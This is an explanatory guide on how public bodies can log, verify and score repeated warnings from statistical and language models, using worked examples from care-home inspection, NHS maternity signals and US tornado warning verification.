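# Recording, checking and weighing repeated model warnings in government decisions

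## What a model warning is and how repetition misleads

A model warning, or alert, is an output of a statistical or machine-learning model that alerts an official to a specified harm or problem because the model rates it likely enough to need attention. Public bodies use such warnings to choose which schools to inspect, which hospital units to check and which closed child-protection cases to look at again. Many of these models run every day, month or quarter on data that has changed only a little, so the same warning often comes back, and officials have to decide how much weight to give the repeat. A repeated warning is a later one of the same kind about the same case, or about a case similar enough to share its history, as with gunshot alerts from one part of Chicago.

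English maternity wards have dealt with this problem since late 2025. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced a system called MOSS, which sends a signal when deaths at a maternity unit look unusual. The unit must then complete a safety check within eight working days. The government is also building an AI early-warning system for unsafe care across the health service, according to Digital Health's *AI system to identify unsafe care 'before it becomes a tragedy'* (2025).

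### From a score to a warning

A decision-support system supplies a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. The Canadian Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023) distinguishes such systems from automated decision-making, where software replaces the official's judgement with little or no human oversight. It puts detection and alerts in a separate, broader class, which ranges from simple rules to fraud detection, but notes that the boundaries between these classes are unclear. A model that ranks care homes for inspectors and flags the worst is both a decision-support system and an alert system.

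Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, gave an unusually plain account of how it built one in *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools*, updated in 2023 and since withdrawn. The aim was to predict which schools rated good would drop below good at their next inspection. Ofsted matched the previous year's inspection results with each school's exam performance, staffing, complaints and parent questionnaire responses. Software used these data to build decision trees that separated schools likely to decline from the rest. Ofsted tested the best tree on inspections from a different period, then ran it on current data to give every school a risk score between 0 and 1. Senior inspectors reviewed the scores alongside recent complaints and statutory notices before deciding which kind of inspection, if any, a school should get.

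A score becomes a warning only when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has set. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also flags more cases where nothing is wrong. Every threshold involves this trade-off, though a good model reduces it. Tierney, Luard and McCarthy (2025) compared five common algorithms on English school data and found that their preferred models beat random selection at every threshold.

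MOSS instead bases its threshold on a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum). Under the formula in NHS England's *Annex 4* to the system's procedures, the total rises each month by the number of deaths and falls by a fixed amount, *k*. This amount is calculated from the number of deaths the unit would have at the national rate and twice that number, which makes *k* about 1.44 times the expected number. A unit that expects one death every two months therefore has a *k* of 0.72, so a month with one death adds 0.28 to the total and a month with none subtracts 0.72. The system sends an amber signal when the total crosses a first line and a red one when it crosses a higher line. Because the total carries over from month to month, an amber signal in May and a red one in July are based partly on the same deaths.

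### Ten thousand care homes

Suppose an inspectorate is responsible for 10,000 care homes. Each quarter, its model flags the homes it predicts will have a serious failure within six months. Suppose 2% of homes will fail in that time. This 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. The model flags 80% of the homes that will fail and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Will fail | Will not fail | All homes |
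|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| All homes | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A warning is borne out if the stated event happens within the stated period, as judged by a test the inspectorate fixed beforehand. The model's precision is the share of its warnings that are borne out, here 160 of 1,140, or 14%. The 40 homes that fail without a flag are misses.

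Six in seven of the model's warnings are false, even though it catches four failures in five, because homes that will not fail outnumber those that will by 49 to 1. The model wrongly flags a tenth of the larger group (980 homes) and correctly flags four fifths of the smaller one (160 homes). Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the problem is real than if it is not. A flag is eight times more probable for a failing home (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of failure by eight, from 1:49 to 8:49. Odds of 8:49 are a probability of 8 in 57, or 14%.

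If the inspectorate ran the same model on 10,000 homes of which 20% were going to fail, it would get 1,600 true warnings and 800 false ones, a precision of 67%. At the original 2%, for at least half the warnings to be right while the model still caught 160 failures, it could wrongly flag no more than 160 of the 9,800 sound homes (1.6%), and few predictions about institutions are that accurate.

A model with a precision of 14% can still be useful. Inspectors who visited 1,140 homes at random would find about 23 that were going to fail; if they followed the flags, they would find 160. A real example is similar. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* (2017) reports a model of English GP practices, 2% of which held the lowest rating, "inadequate". Tested on past inspections, the model would have caught 95% of the inadequate practices by sending inspectors to one practice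 in five. These figures imply that fewer than one visit in ten would have found an inadequate practice. The model was still useful, because a similar one built only on the regulator's published clinical indicators would have caught just 30% with the same number of visits. The team's model for care homes did much worse than the one for GPs, so a real inspectorate might have a less accurate model than the invented one does.

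The regulator of English hospitals checked its own targeting in a way that others could copy. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the regulator inspected the tenth of health trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) with the worst risk profiles, plus a random sample of the rest. In 2006 inspectors overturned the trust's own claim to meet a standard in 26% of the high-risk checks and 13% of the random ones. Selecting by risk doubled the rate of overturned claims, but about three quarters of the high-risk checks still overturned nothing.

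Overall accuracy hides all this. The care-home model is right about 8,980 of 10,000 homes, or 90%. A model that never issued a warning would be right about 98% but would be useless. The health research charity Picker had a similar problem when it tried to predict GP practice ratings from patient surveys. In that case, 72% of practices were rated "good", and Picker's decision trees did no better than assuming every practice had the same rating.

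Official descriptions of confidence can mislead in the opposite direction. NHS England describes an amber maternity signal as 95% confidence that the rise in deaths is real, and a red one as 99%. According to its method annex, it set the amber line so that a unit where nothing had changed would cross it on average once in 20 steps, and the red line once in 100. It counts these as false positive rates of 5% and 1%. A false positive rate is the share of sound cases that get a flag. This differs from the share of flags that are sound cases, which also depends on the base rate. If 100 units have not changed and each step is a month, about five will show amber in an average month by chance. If one further unit has doubled its death rate and also signals, about one in six amber signals is real. The care-home model has a false positive rate of 10%, so by the same wording each of its warnings would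 carry 90% confidence, but only 14% of them are right.

Officials want scores to be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if about 30 in every 100 homes with a score of 0.3 go on to fail, the scores at that level are calibrated. A model can rank homes well and still be badly calibrated, and nobody can tell from a score alone whether the model is calibrated.

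### Two ways to misread a repeat

The model flags one home at the start of January, again in April and again in July. Two inspectors disagree about what to do, and either could be wrong. One counts July's flag as a third piece of evidence and wants to inspect the home at once. Her colleague points out that the first two flags came to nothing and leaves the home alone. His decision not to follow the system's output is called an override.

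Suppose, for simplicity, that each home is either failing or sound all year, and that the model's mistakes each quarter are independent of its mistakes in other quarters. About 102 of the 200 failing homes would get three flags in a row, compared with about 10 of the 9,800 sound homes. A home with three flags would then have a 91% chance of failing, so the first inspector would be right to hurry.

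Suppose instead that the mistakes fall on the same homes every time, because those homes share a lasting, harmless feature that the model treats as a sign of danger, such as taking many residents who are close to death. The same 1,140 homes are flagged in January, April and July, and 160 of them are going to fail. A home with three flags therefore still has a 14% chance of failing, so the second and third flags add no information. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and an inspector who sees three flags cannot tell where.

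Lasting, harmless causes of warnings are fairly common. The public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, commissioned statisticians to examine whether monitoring GPs' death rates could have exposed him earlier. As Spiegelhalter and colleagues recount, the analysis showed that it could have, but a pilot showed that many other doctors would have triggered warnings for blameless reasons, such as looking after elderly people in care homes. Such a doctor would presumably trigger another warning the next year for the same reason. NHS England's *Annex 5* acknowledges that maternity sites with newborn intensive care and heart surgery may trigger warnings more often because they take babies with a known high risk of dying. Staff there must still do the safety check every time, which guards against missing a real decline but leads to repeated checks that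 a busy team may come to treat as paperwork.

Repeated warnings that share data have the same effect, even when no lasting feature of the case causes them. A red maternity signal that follows an amber one counts many of the same deaths again. After a red signal, the running total returns to zero. Any further signal must therefore come from new deaths and is stronger evidence, although a heart-surgery site would still have its unusual patients. NHS England's *Annex 3* warns staff that the reset does not mean the problem has gone away.

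Treating repetition as confirmation has sent innocent people to court. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The software was neither AI nor a warning model, but the same reasoning applies to repeated model warnings. Hundreds of shortfalls reported by one faulty system are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds, yet managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. The paper classes the case as automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even against contrary evidence. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong output or to do nothing because no alert came, as when an inspector doesn't visit one of the 40 missed homes.

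Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, shows the danger of explaining away repeated warnings. From mid-2007 it triggered alerts for high mortality on two surveillance systems and for several kinds of patient. The trust repeatedly attributed them to the way it coded its records. This was plausible, because bad coding would have triggered both systems at once and many alerts did have innocent explanations. The regulator took up only 42 of the 85 alerts it received between August 2007 and July 2008 with the trusts concerned. In March 2008 it opened an investigation into Mid Staffordshire, which found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures. The number of alerts could not have shown which explanation was right, so someone had to investigate the hospital itself.

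Officials who receive many warnings, especially uninformative ones, tend to respond less and less, which is known as alert fatigue. Experimenters have studied this and automation bias at some length. The decline is easy to understand when most warnings are false alarms. With a precision of 14%, two warnings picked at random will both be false alarms about three times in four, and ten in a row will be false alarms 22% of the time. An inspector can therefore see ten false alarms from a model that is working as designed. Her colleague has also made a simpler mistake. At the start of July, only January's warning has run its six months. April's has three months left, so it can't yet be counted as correct or false.

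A track record would settle their argument, meaning a scored history of earlier warnings of the same kind, including the misses. The inspectorate could look up every home the model had flagged three quarters in a row and count how many failed within six months of the third flag. Even the number of such homes would help. It should be about 112 if the model's mistakes are independent from quarter to quarter, and 1,140 if they recur at the same homes.

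Very little of this is possible without preparation. The inspectorate has to record each warning when the model issues it, along with the event and the period it refers to. If the model's October scores overwrite its July scores, nobody can later establish what information the inspector had when she made her decision. Once the period is over, staff check whether the event happened, and then score the warnings and the misses together. An official needs those results to weigh a repeated warning. The results also have to go back to the inspectors who receive the warnings and the people who maintain the model, and somebody with the authority to move the threshold or switch the model off has to review them.

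## What to record when a model issues a warning

The inspectorate can record its warnings in a log, with one entry each time the model scores a home. Software can fill in most of an entry immediately, and the official adds the rest when deciding what to do.

Existing formats cover only parts of such an entry. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 ways of recording automated decisions and found that each served a narrow purpose, such as showing which rule a system applied or where its data came from. For example, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for tracing the origin of data has no specific category for the reasons behind an action. Solozobov was arguing for a new format that combines the inputs, logic, confidence, any human override and time in one record per decision.

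### One entry for one care home

This is a complete entry for the July flag, once the official has decided what to do.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Care home 4417 |
| Time | Scored on 1 July 2026 at 06:00, using data received by 24 June |
| Model version | 3.2, in use since 1 April 2026 |
| Input snapshot | Copy of all 40 inputs, including 11 deaths and 3 complaints in six months and no registered manager since December |
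| Score | 0.19 |
| Threshold | 0.05, so the system issued a warning |
| Event and period | Serious failure (definition 2) between 1 July and 31 December 2026 |
| Earlier warnings | 1 January: period over, no serious failure. 1 April: open until 30 September. 34 of 40 inputs unchanged since April |
| Official's own view | 3 July, 10:09: 5% chance of serious failure, no visit needed before October |
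| What the official saw | 3 July, 10:14: "High risk. Also flagged in January and April. Main factors: deaths, complaints, no manager" |
| Action | Override: no visit, phone call to the home on 6 July, look again after October's scores |
| Reason | "Most of the deaths were residents admitted for end-of-life care. The last two flags came to nothing." |
| Outcome | To be added in January 2027 |

The case number should be tied to the home. If it were tied to the owner, a sale in May would make the repeat warning in July look like a first warning. The entry has two dates because the model runs on slightly old data. A complaint that arrived on 26 June, for example, cannot have affected this score.

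January's flag came from version 3.1 of the model and July's from version 3.2. Staff need the version number because one version's past accuracy may not apply to the next. They also need it to explain changes in the model's flags, since a new version can flag a home for the first time even when nothing at the home has changed.

The input snapshot has to be a copy, because people correct and backdate records in a live database. Suppose a clerk enters a June complaint in August. An analyst who reruns the July model in December would include a complaint the model did not have in July, and the model would look better than it was. Comparing snapshots also shows how much of a repeated warning rests on new information. Here only six of the 40 inputs have changed since April, so most of July's warning rests on old information.

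Staff need the score to check the model's calibration. They also need the threshold, because thresholds change. A home flagged in April but not in July may have improved, or the inspectorate may have raised the threshold.

The entry states the event and the period that the warning covers, so that people can later check whether it came true. It refers to a numbered definition of the event, so that a later change of wording does not alter what old warnings predicted. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) lists unsystematic conflict data, with no consistent measures of risks and triggers, among the main obstacles to predicting wars and coups with AI.

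The official has to record his view of the home before he sees the warning, because afterwards nobody can tell what he would have thought without it. With several hundred such entries, the inspectorate could compare officials' estimates with the model's scores and with what happened, to see whether the warnings added anything. The comparison is imperfect because this official already knew about the January and April flags, which may have influenced his 5% estimate. It also fails if an official's list contains only flagged homes, since being on the list then reveals the warning. Including some homes that scored below the threshold would solve that.

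Staff need a record of the action to see whether the official followed the warning and to judge the outcome, because an inspection can prevent the failure that the model predicted. The reason is most useful when it includes claims that staff can check, and this one includes two. Admission records will show whether the deaths were mostly of residents in end-of-life care. The claim about the last two flags is wrong, because April's warning was still open. The record of what the official saw shows that his screen listed the earlier flags without their end dates, which explains the mistake. If he had written "professional judgement" instead, nobody would have found the error or known that the screen needed fixing.

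An official sometimes rejects a model's advice and also corrects its reasoning. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives an example record for a faulty machine in which a system scored two explanations, a broken sensor at 0.91 and a broken linkage at 0.84. A reviewer struck out one argument for the sensor because it did not apply to that serial number, and added a note that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score fell to −1.02 and the reviewer chose the linkage. The record keeps the scores from before and after the changes, each step the reviewer took and the reason for it. If the new score had replaced the old one, later readers would have credited the system with an answer that the reviewer supplied.

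### Fixing the entry before the outcome is known

By January 2027 everyone at the inspectorate will know whether home 4417 failed, and this will affect how they remember July. An official whose home failed has a motive to recall having been worried, and the team that maintains the model has a motive to interpret "serious failure" broadly enough to include whatever happened. The log should therefore lock the model's part of the entry when the system issues the warning and the official's part when he decides. Anyone who later finds a mistake adds a correction as a new entry, and staff add the outcome the same way.

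*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a simple way to expose later changes. Software computes a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so the entries form a chain. If somebody changes the official's 5% to 25% in December, the entry no longer matches its recorded hash, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the altered entry. The researchers built a small open-source program to show that this works with ordinary AI software, but they had not tested it in a public body.

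A person who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recompute every hash after it. The inspectorate can guard against this by giving the latest hash to an outside body each quarter. But a hash can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. For example, an official could read the warning and then type in 5% as his own view. The software can prevent that by hiding the warning until he has entered a figure.

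### Homes below the threshold and warnings nobody saw

If the log holds only warnings, it leaves out the 40 homes that fail without a flag. Staff could find them by crossing the flagged homes off a list of all the failures, but the remaining list would mix together misses that need different remedies. The model scored some of these homes too low, could not score others because data were missing, and flagged others in warnings that the software hid.

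Recording low scores also lets the inspectorate check what a different threshold would have done. If 15 of the 40 missed homes scored between 0.03 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.03 would have caught them, and the inspectorate could count from the log how many sound homes it would also have flagged. Without the scores, the inspectorate would have to lower the threshold and wait six months to find out.

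A quarter in which the model scores a home without flagging it is also evidence about that home. Suppose the model has flagged two homes twice each, but has scored one of them in three quarters and the other in six. Under the earlier assumptions of stable homes and independent mistakes, the chance that the home is failing is 22% for the first and 0.3% for the second. A log of warnings alone would show two flags for each home, with nothing to distinguish them.

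Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, found the same defect in software that reads several documents and counts how many support a conclusion. In one example, a conclusion supported by two documents has a probability of 39% if the software read three documents, and about 0.1% if it read six. These figures hold only if the software checked every document for support. Similarly, a home that the model could not score in April needs an entry marked "not scored", because a gap could be mistaken for a low score.

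Some alert systems hide repeats or merge related warnings to save officials' time. If a model flagged the same 1,140 homes every quarter and the software hid any repeat within a year, inspectors would see 1,140 warnings in January and none for the rest of the year, although the model issued 4,560. If home 4417 failed in November after a hidden July warning, the log should show that the July warning was correct but the hiding rule kept it from the inspector. Each hidden warning therefore needs its own entry, which names the rule that hid it and links to the warning the official saw.

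If the software merges warnings about four homes with the same owner into one message, the log needs four entries, because one home may fail while the others do not. A warning that reaches an inspector both by email and on a dashboard needs only one entry, because a second would wrongly suggest that the model had repeated the warning.

### Warnings written by language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could read a home's complaints, inspection notes and local news coverage each quarter and write the inspector a short briefing. Such a briefing has no fixed list of inputs and may have no score, so the log needs other fields.

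*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes that, for every important decision made with AI, organisations record the model and prompt version, the retrieved material, the reviewer and the person finally responsible. This proposal has no legal force. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template it used and which settings were active. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

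For the inspectorate, the prompt means everything the model received, including standing instructions that the official never sees. The settings include how much randomness the software allows in choosing words. This randomness means the same prompt can produce different briefings, so the log must also include each briefing's full text. If an inspector asks three times and gets one alarming answer and two calm ones, all three belong in the log. The model version needs an exact release number, since a supplier can change the model without changing its name.

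The log should hold copies of the retrieved documents because web pages change and links break. The copies also show whether a repeated warning is partly a copy of an earlier one. If the July documents include April's briefing, the model may be restating its earlier warning in new words. Wu similarly notes that when a model reads each source along with a summary of earlier ones, its conclusions are no longer independent. Wu's format records where each conclusion came from, so that several readings of the same original material do not count as separate confirmation.

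A language model will usually explain its warning if asked, and the log should keep the explanation as part of the output. The explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached the warning. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that the reasons for such a system's decision exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people cannot yet interpret. It concludes that AI-assisted government needs a new kind of record. An inspector can still check the facts in an explanation, for instance whether the home has had no manager since December.

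The larger difficulty is that prose can warn without predicting anything. A briefing might read:

> Home 4417 shows worrying signs around staffing. The situation could deteriorate, and inspectors may wish to keep the home under close review.

If the home fails, this will look like a good warning. If it does not, the briefing only said that things "could" get worse. Nobody can score it. A checkable version states an event, a probability and a deadline:

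> There is a 15% probability that Home 4417 will have a serious failure (definition 2) between 1 July and 31 December 2026. The grounds are that the home has had no registered manager since December and has had three complaints about night staffing since January.

The simplest way to get a specific warning is to ask for one in the prompt. If the model gives only a vague one, an official can rewrite it, but the rewrite is an interpretation. "Could deteriorate" might mean 10% to one reader and 40% to another. The log should therefore keep the original text beside the rewrite and name whoever rewrote it. The official has to finish the rewrite before the outcome is known. Two officials could rewrite a few briefings separately to see how much their figures differ.

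Officials should not take the 15% at face value either. Earlier research found language models' stated confidence poorly calibrated, so Wu ignores it and groups a model's conclusions by observable features, such as whether the source was long enough to be informative and whether the model gave reasons grounded in it. Wu then calculates each group's error rate from past outcomes. The inspectorate could log the stated 15% now and later compare it with how often similar warnings proved correct.

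The prompt must also let the model answer that it has no warning to give. Wu notes that a language model asked for a conclusion will supply one whether or not the evidence supports it. An inspector who asks for "the main risks at this home" every quarter will get some each time, so the repeated warnings will reveal little about the home. The log needs an entry when the model gives no warning, just as it does when an ordinary model's score is low. If one briefing covers a whole region, the entry should list every home whose documents the model read. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model found nothing to warn about at an unmentioned home or never read its documents.

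### Technical standards for logging

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final-draft stage but was not yet final when Smith (2026) reported on it on 5 June in *Two standards, one architecture*. The version that national standards bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the typical parts of a log entry as a time, a source, an event type, the content and a severity level. It gives a user's override as an example of an event and accepts entries that people write by hand.

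A European companion standard is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), draft prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May. It builds on the international standard and links it to the EU's AI Act. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it covers how to choose events to log, how to monitor a system in use and what user instructions must contain.

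A public body could use the international draft to structure the care-home entry, but would have to decide for itself what to record. Under the draft, organisations should choose which events to log according to risk, and explain their criteria in the system's documentation. An inspectorate might conclude that only scores above the threshold matter, and so have no record of the cases the model missed. It should state in the documentation that every score, including a low one, is a relevant event.

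Recent work on audit trails has a similar gap because it is mostly meant to show who changed or approved what. Ojewale and colleagues propose core fields that identify the event, the time, the person or system responsible, the model, the data and the deployment, with everything else under "details". An auditor could use these fields to find out which model produced July's warning and who approved it. The inspectorate would also have to record the predicted event, the probability and the deadline to check whether the warning was right.

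The ISO/IEC draft also says that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. An inspectorate should expect to add fields after the first few quarters. It can't fill in those fields for earlier warnings if it didn't save the data, which is a good reason to save full input snapshots from the start.

### What the log costs

An ordinary model's records take up little space. Ten thousand homes with 40 inputs each, scored four times a year, produce 1.6 million values, or about 13 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. A language model's documents take far more space, though the inspectorate can store each document once and refer to it in later entries. Systems that make thousands of decisions a second are harder to log, and for these Solozobov suggests keeping basic time data for every event, a sample of fuller records for events above a threshold, and complete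 records for high-stakes decisions. A public body that adopts this approach should still record every warning, and the score and case number for every case, because a missing entry breaks the link between a repeated warning and the earlier ones.

Privacy is a more serious problem. The snapshot of home 4417 includes deaths and complaints, some of which will concern identifiable people. The problem would be worse with a child-protection model, because logging its low scores means keeping a file on thousands of families it gave no warning about. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full material in a separate store that fewer people can open. This also helps when someone has a right to have their data erased, because staff can delete the material from the separate store without breaking the chain of hashes. However, nobody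 can recover a deleted document from its hash, so each deletion makes it harder to explain why the model gave the score it did.

Deleting entries too early would defeat the purpose of the log. Solozobov cites the EU AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months. Under that minimum, an inspectorate could delete a July entry in January, just as the warning's outcome became known.

The main burden of keeping these records is probably officials' time. Software can fill in every field except the official's own view, the action, the reason and, later, the outcome. If the first three take three minutes per warning, 1,140 warnings a quarter will take 57 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's work. If they take ten minutes, the total is 190 hours, and busy officials will start to write "as discussed" in the reason field. The inspectorate could save time by asking for the official's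 own view on only a random sample of homes, some flagged and some not. It would then need longer to learn whether the warnings add anything to what officials already know, but the comparison would still be fair. It can't sample the action and the reason in this way, because staff will need them for each home whose outcome they have to judge.

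## Checking warnings against events and scoring them

The July warning about home 4417 expires on 31 December 2026. In January, staff have to check whether the home had a serious failure in those six months, and do the same for every other home the model scored. Weather forecasters call this work verification. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), a rulebook for the US public forecaster, defines it as matching warnings and forecasts with observations to see how good the predictions were. It compares a forecast to an experiment, which is not complete until the result is known.

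### Matching warnings to events

Staff need a definition of the event that two people working independently would apply in the same way. "A resident died or went to hospital because of poor care" is workable, but "standards fell seriously" is too vague. The definition should also exclude anything the inspectorate does in response to the warning. If an enforcement order counts as a serious failure, and inspectors issue more orders at homes because the model flagged them, the model will seem more accurate than it is.

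Staff should score a warning by the date the harm happened rather than the date it was discovered, because the model predicts the harm itself. Suppose a July warning is checked in January, and an inspector finds out in February that residents of the home went without their medication in November. The warning was right, but the January check would have recorded it as a false alarm. January's results are therefore provisional, and staff should check again a few months later for failures that came to light late.

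Warnings about places need a boundary as well. If the event happens even one street outside the marked area, the warning counts as a false alarm and the event counts as a miss. Staff may want to note it as a near miss, but they should not move the boundary afterwards to include it.

Next, staff link the log to records of failures, such as inspection reports, hospital admissions and coroners' findings. A failure filed under a home's old name will not match the home's entry in the log, so a correct warning is counted as a false alarm. Staff therefore have to check every unmatched failure by hand.

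A single failure can also match several warnings. If the model flags a home in January and April and the home fails in May, both warnings are correct, but the model has caught only one failure. The inspectorate should count warnings when it calculates precision and failures when it calculates how many the model caught. Otherwise, repeated warnings about the same failure could inflate the model's detection figures.

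Inspectors look harder at flagged homes, so they undercount the failures the model missed. Suppose they find all 160 failures among the flagged homes but only 20 of the 40 among the rest. The model will seem to have flagged 160 of 180 failures (89%), when it actually flagged 160 of 200 (80%). Visiting a random sample of unflagged homes would help, but the sample has to be large. Only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged homes fail, so inspectors would find about two failures in 500 visits.

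Some cases will remain unclear, such as when a resident with advanced dementia dies after a fall. The person judging such a case should not know whether the model flagged the home, because a high score makes neglect seem more likely. Staff can remove the score, the warning and the official's action from the file, and mix flagged homes with unflagged ones. Two people should judge some of the same cases, to show how much the results depend on who judges them. When Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored six years of Canadian intelligence forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, two experts from outside the intelligence team judged separate sets of outcomes plus 50 shared ones, and agreed on 90% of the shared ones. If judges disagree on 10% of cases, a difference of one or two percentage points in precision is little evidence that one model is better than another.

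If nobody can tell what happened, the outcome is "unknown", not "false". Suppose staff confirm that 160 of the 1,140 flagged homes failed and 900 did not, but can't establish what happened at the other 80, which closed or lost their records. Precision is then between 14%, if none of the 80 failed, and 21%, if all of them did. An inspectorate that recorded the 80 as false alarms would report 14%, and readers would not know that the true figure could be higher. Unknowns can be common. Mandel and Barnes could not get a clear outcome for about a fifth of the forecasts that included a number, usually because the analyst had worded the forecast too loosely.

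### How the United States checks tornado warnings

US forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's data page *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*. Weather Service staff compare these warnings with reports from storm spotters and surveys of storm damage. A weak tornado that crosses empty land at night could leave no trace, so a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

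The Weather Service has used the same scoring rules since October 2007. A warning covers an area along the storm's likely path for a stated time. Staff divide each tornado's track into one-minute segments and count a segment as warned if it fell inside the area while the warning was in force. A tornado that lasted 20 minutes, 15 of them under a warning, scores 75%. The official detection figure is the average of these scores over all the year's tornadoes. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings with no tornado, or one minus the precision. A segment's lead time is the time between the warning and the segment, or zero if the segment was unwarned. Staff average lead times over each tornado and then over all the year's tornadoes.

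The inspector general of the US Department of Commerce commissioned an outside review of these figures. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, recalculated the figures from the original data for 2008 to 2022 and compared them with the official goals.

| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
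| Detection | At least 72% | Not met since 2011 |
| Lead time | At least 13 minutes | Not met since 2011 |
| False alarm ratio | At most 71% | Met in 9 of the 12 years to 2022 |

The Department of Commerce's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) refers readers to the department's 2027 budget documents for newer results. A year that meets the false-alarm goal can still have a precision of only 29%, about twice that of the invented care-home model.

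Detection and lead time both fell after 2011, while false alarms became slightly less common. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including one in Joplin, Missouri. Issuing fewer warnings would reduce false alarms but also leave more tornadoes without a warning. If the service had published only its false alarm ratio, readers would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in detection and lead time.

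The published definition of lead time doesn't match how the service calculates it. The public page defines lead time as the gap between the warning and the tornado. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas lasted 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. By the public definition its lead time was zero. The service's formula gives 2.65 minutes because it also counts the later parts of the track, which the tornado reached up to nine minutes after the warning. Over all tornadoes since 2017, the formula adds 0.85 minutes, or 12%. The formula also gives longer tornadoes higher lead times. If a warning is in force from the start, each extra minute on the ground adds 30 seconds to the average, even though the forecaster has done no better.

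When a model repeats a warning about a home, the inspectorate should measure lead time from the earliest warning still open when the home fails. Suppose the model flags a home in January, April and July, and the home fails on 10 August. January's warning expired at the end of June, so it was wrong and should not count. April's warning was the earliest still open, so the lead time is a little over four months. Counting from July would give about six weeks and understate how long the inspectorate had to act.

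### Precision, detection and the Brier score

For the care-home model, the two basic scores are:

- Precision = warnings borne out ÷ all warnings with a known outcome = 160 ÷ 1,140 = 14%
- Detection rate = events that had a warning ÷ all events = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

Both treat a home that scored 0.06 and a home that scored 0.90 as the same, because both are above the threshold. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. For each home, staff take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all *N* cases, where *p* is the probability and *o* is the outcome:

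Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The model gave home 4417 a 19% chance of failure, and the official gave it 5%. If the home does not fail, the model's squared error is 0.19², or 0.036, and the official's is 0.0025. If it does fail, the model's is 0.66 and the official's is 0.90. The result for one home is not enough to tell which of them forecasts better.

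A calibration table shows where the probabilities go wrong. Staff group the homes by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that failed. These are invented results for the 10,000 homes:

| Score | Homes | Average score | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 8,860 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 600 | 0.07 | 42 | 7% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 300 | 0.15 | 45 | 15% |
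| 0.20 to 0.50 | 200 | 0.30 | 50 | 25% |
| Above 0.50 | 40 | 0.75 | 23 | 58% |

The scores are about right up to 0.20, a range that includes home 4417, but too high at the top. If the 40 highest-scoring homes had a 75% chance of failing, 23 or fewer would fail only about 1% of the time. The shortfall between 0.20 and 0.50 is less convincing, since chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

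If every home had its group's average score, the model's Brier score would be 0.0166. That score is so good mostly because failures are rare. Someone who knew nothing about the individual homes and gave each a 2% chance of failure would score 0.0196. The model therefore improves on the base rate by about 15%. Forecasters use the term "skill" for this improvement over a simple reference forecast, and the National Weather Service, in its rulebook, prefers it to plain accuracy for judging quality.

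It lists persistence, which assumes that nothing will change, as one of its reference forecasts. This is a useful comparison for repeated warnings. The inspectorate could score April's list of flagged homes against the same failures as July's list. If April's list does as well, the model's July run added nothing.

None of these scores includes the cost of an error. The rulebook says forecasters may deliberately over-warn about a rare event when a miss would be very expensive, and gives fog at airports as an example. A forecast can also be accurate but useless, such as one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

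### Choosing which earlier warnings are similar

The official responsible for home 4417 wants to know how often earlier warnings like this one proved correct, and the answer depends on which ones he counts. Warnings proved correct for 14% of all 1,140 flags and for 15% of the 300 homes with scores between 0.10 and 0.20. If he counts only homes on their third flag in a row, he might have 60 cases. If he also requires a missing manager and many residents in end-of-life care, he might have five. Each restriction makes the cases more like home 4417 but leaves fewer of them, so the percentage becomes less reliable.

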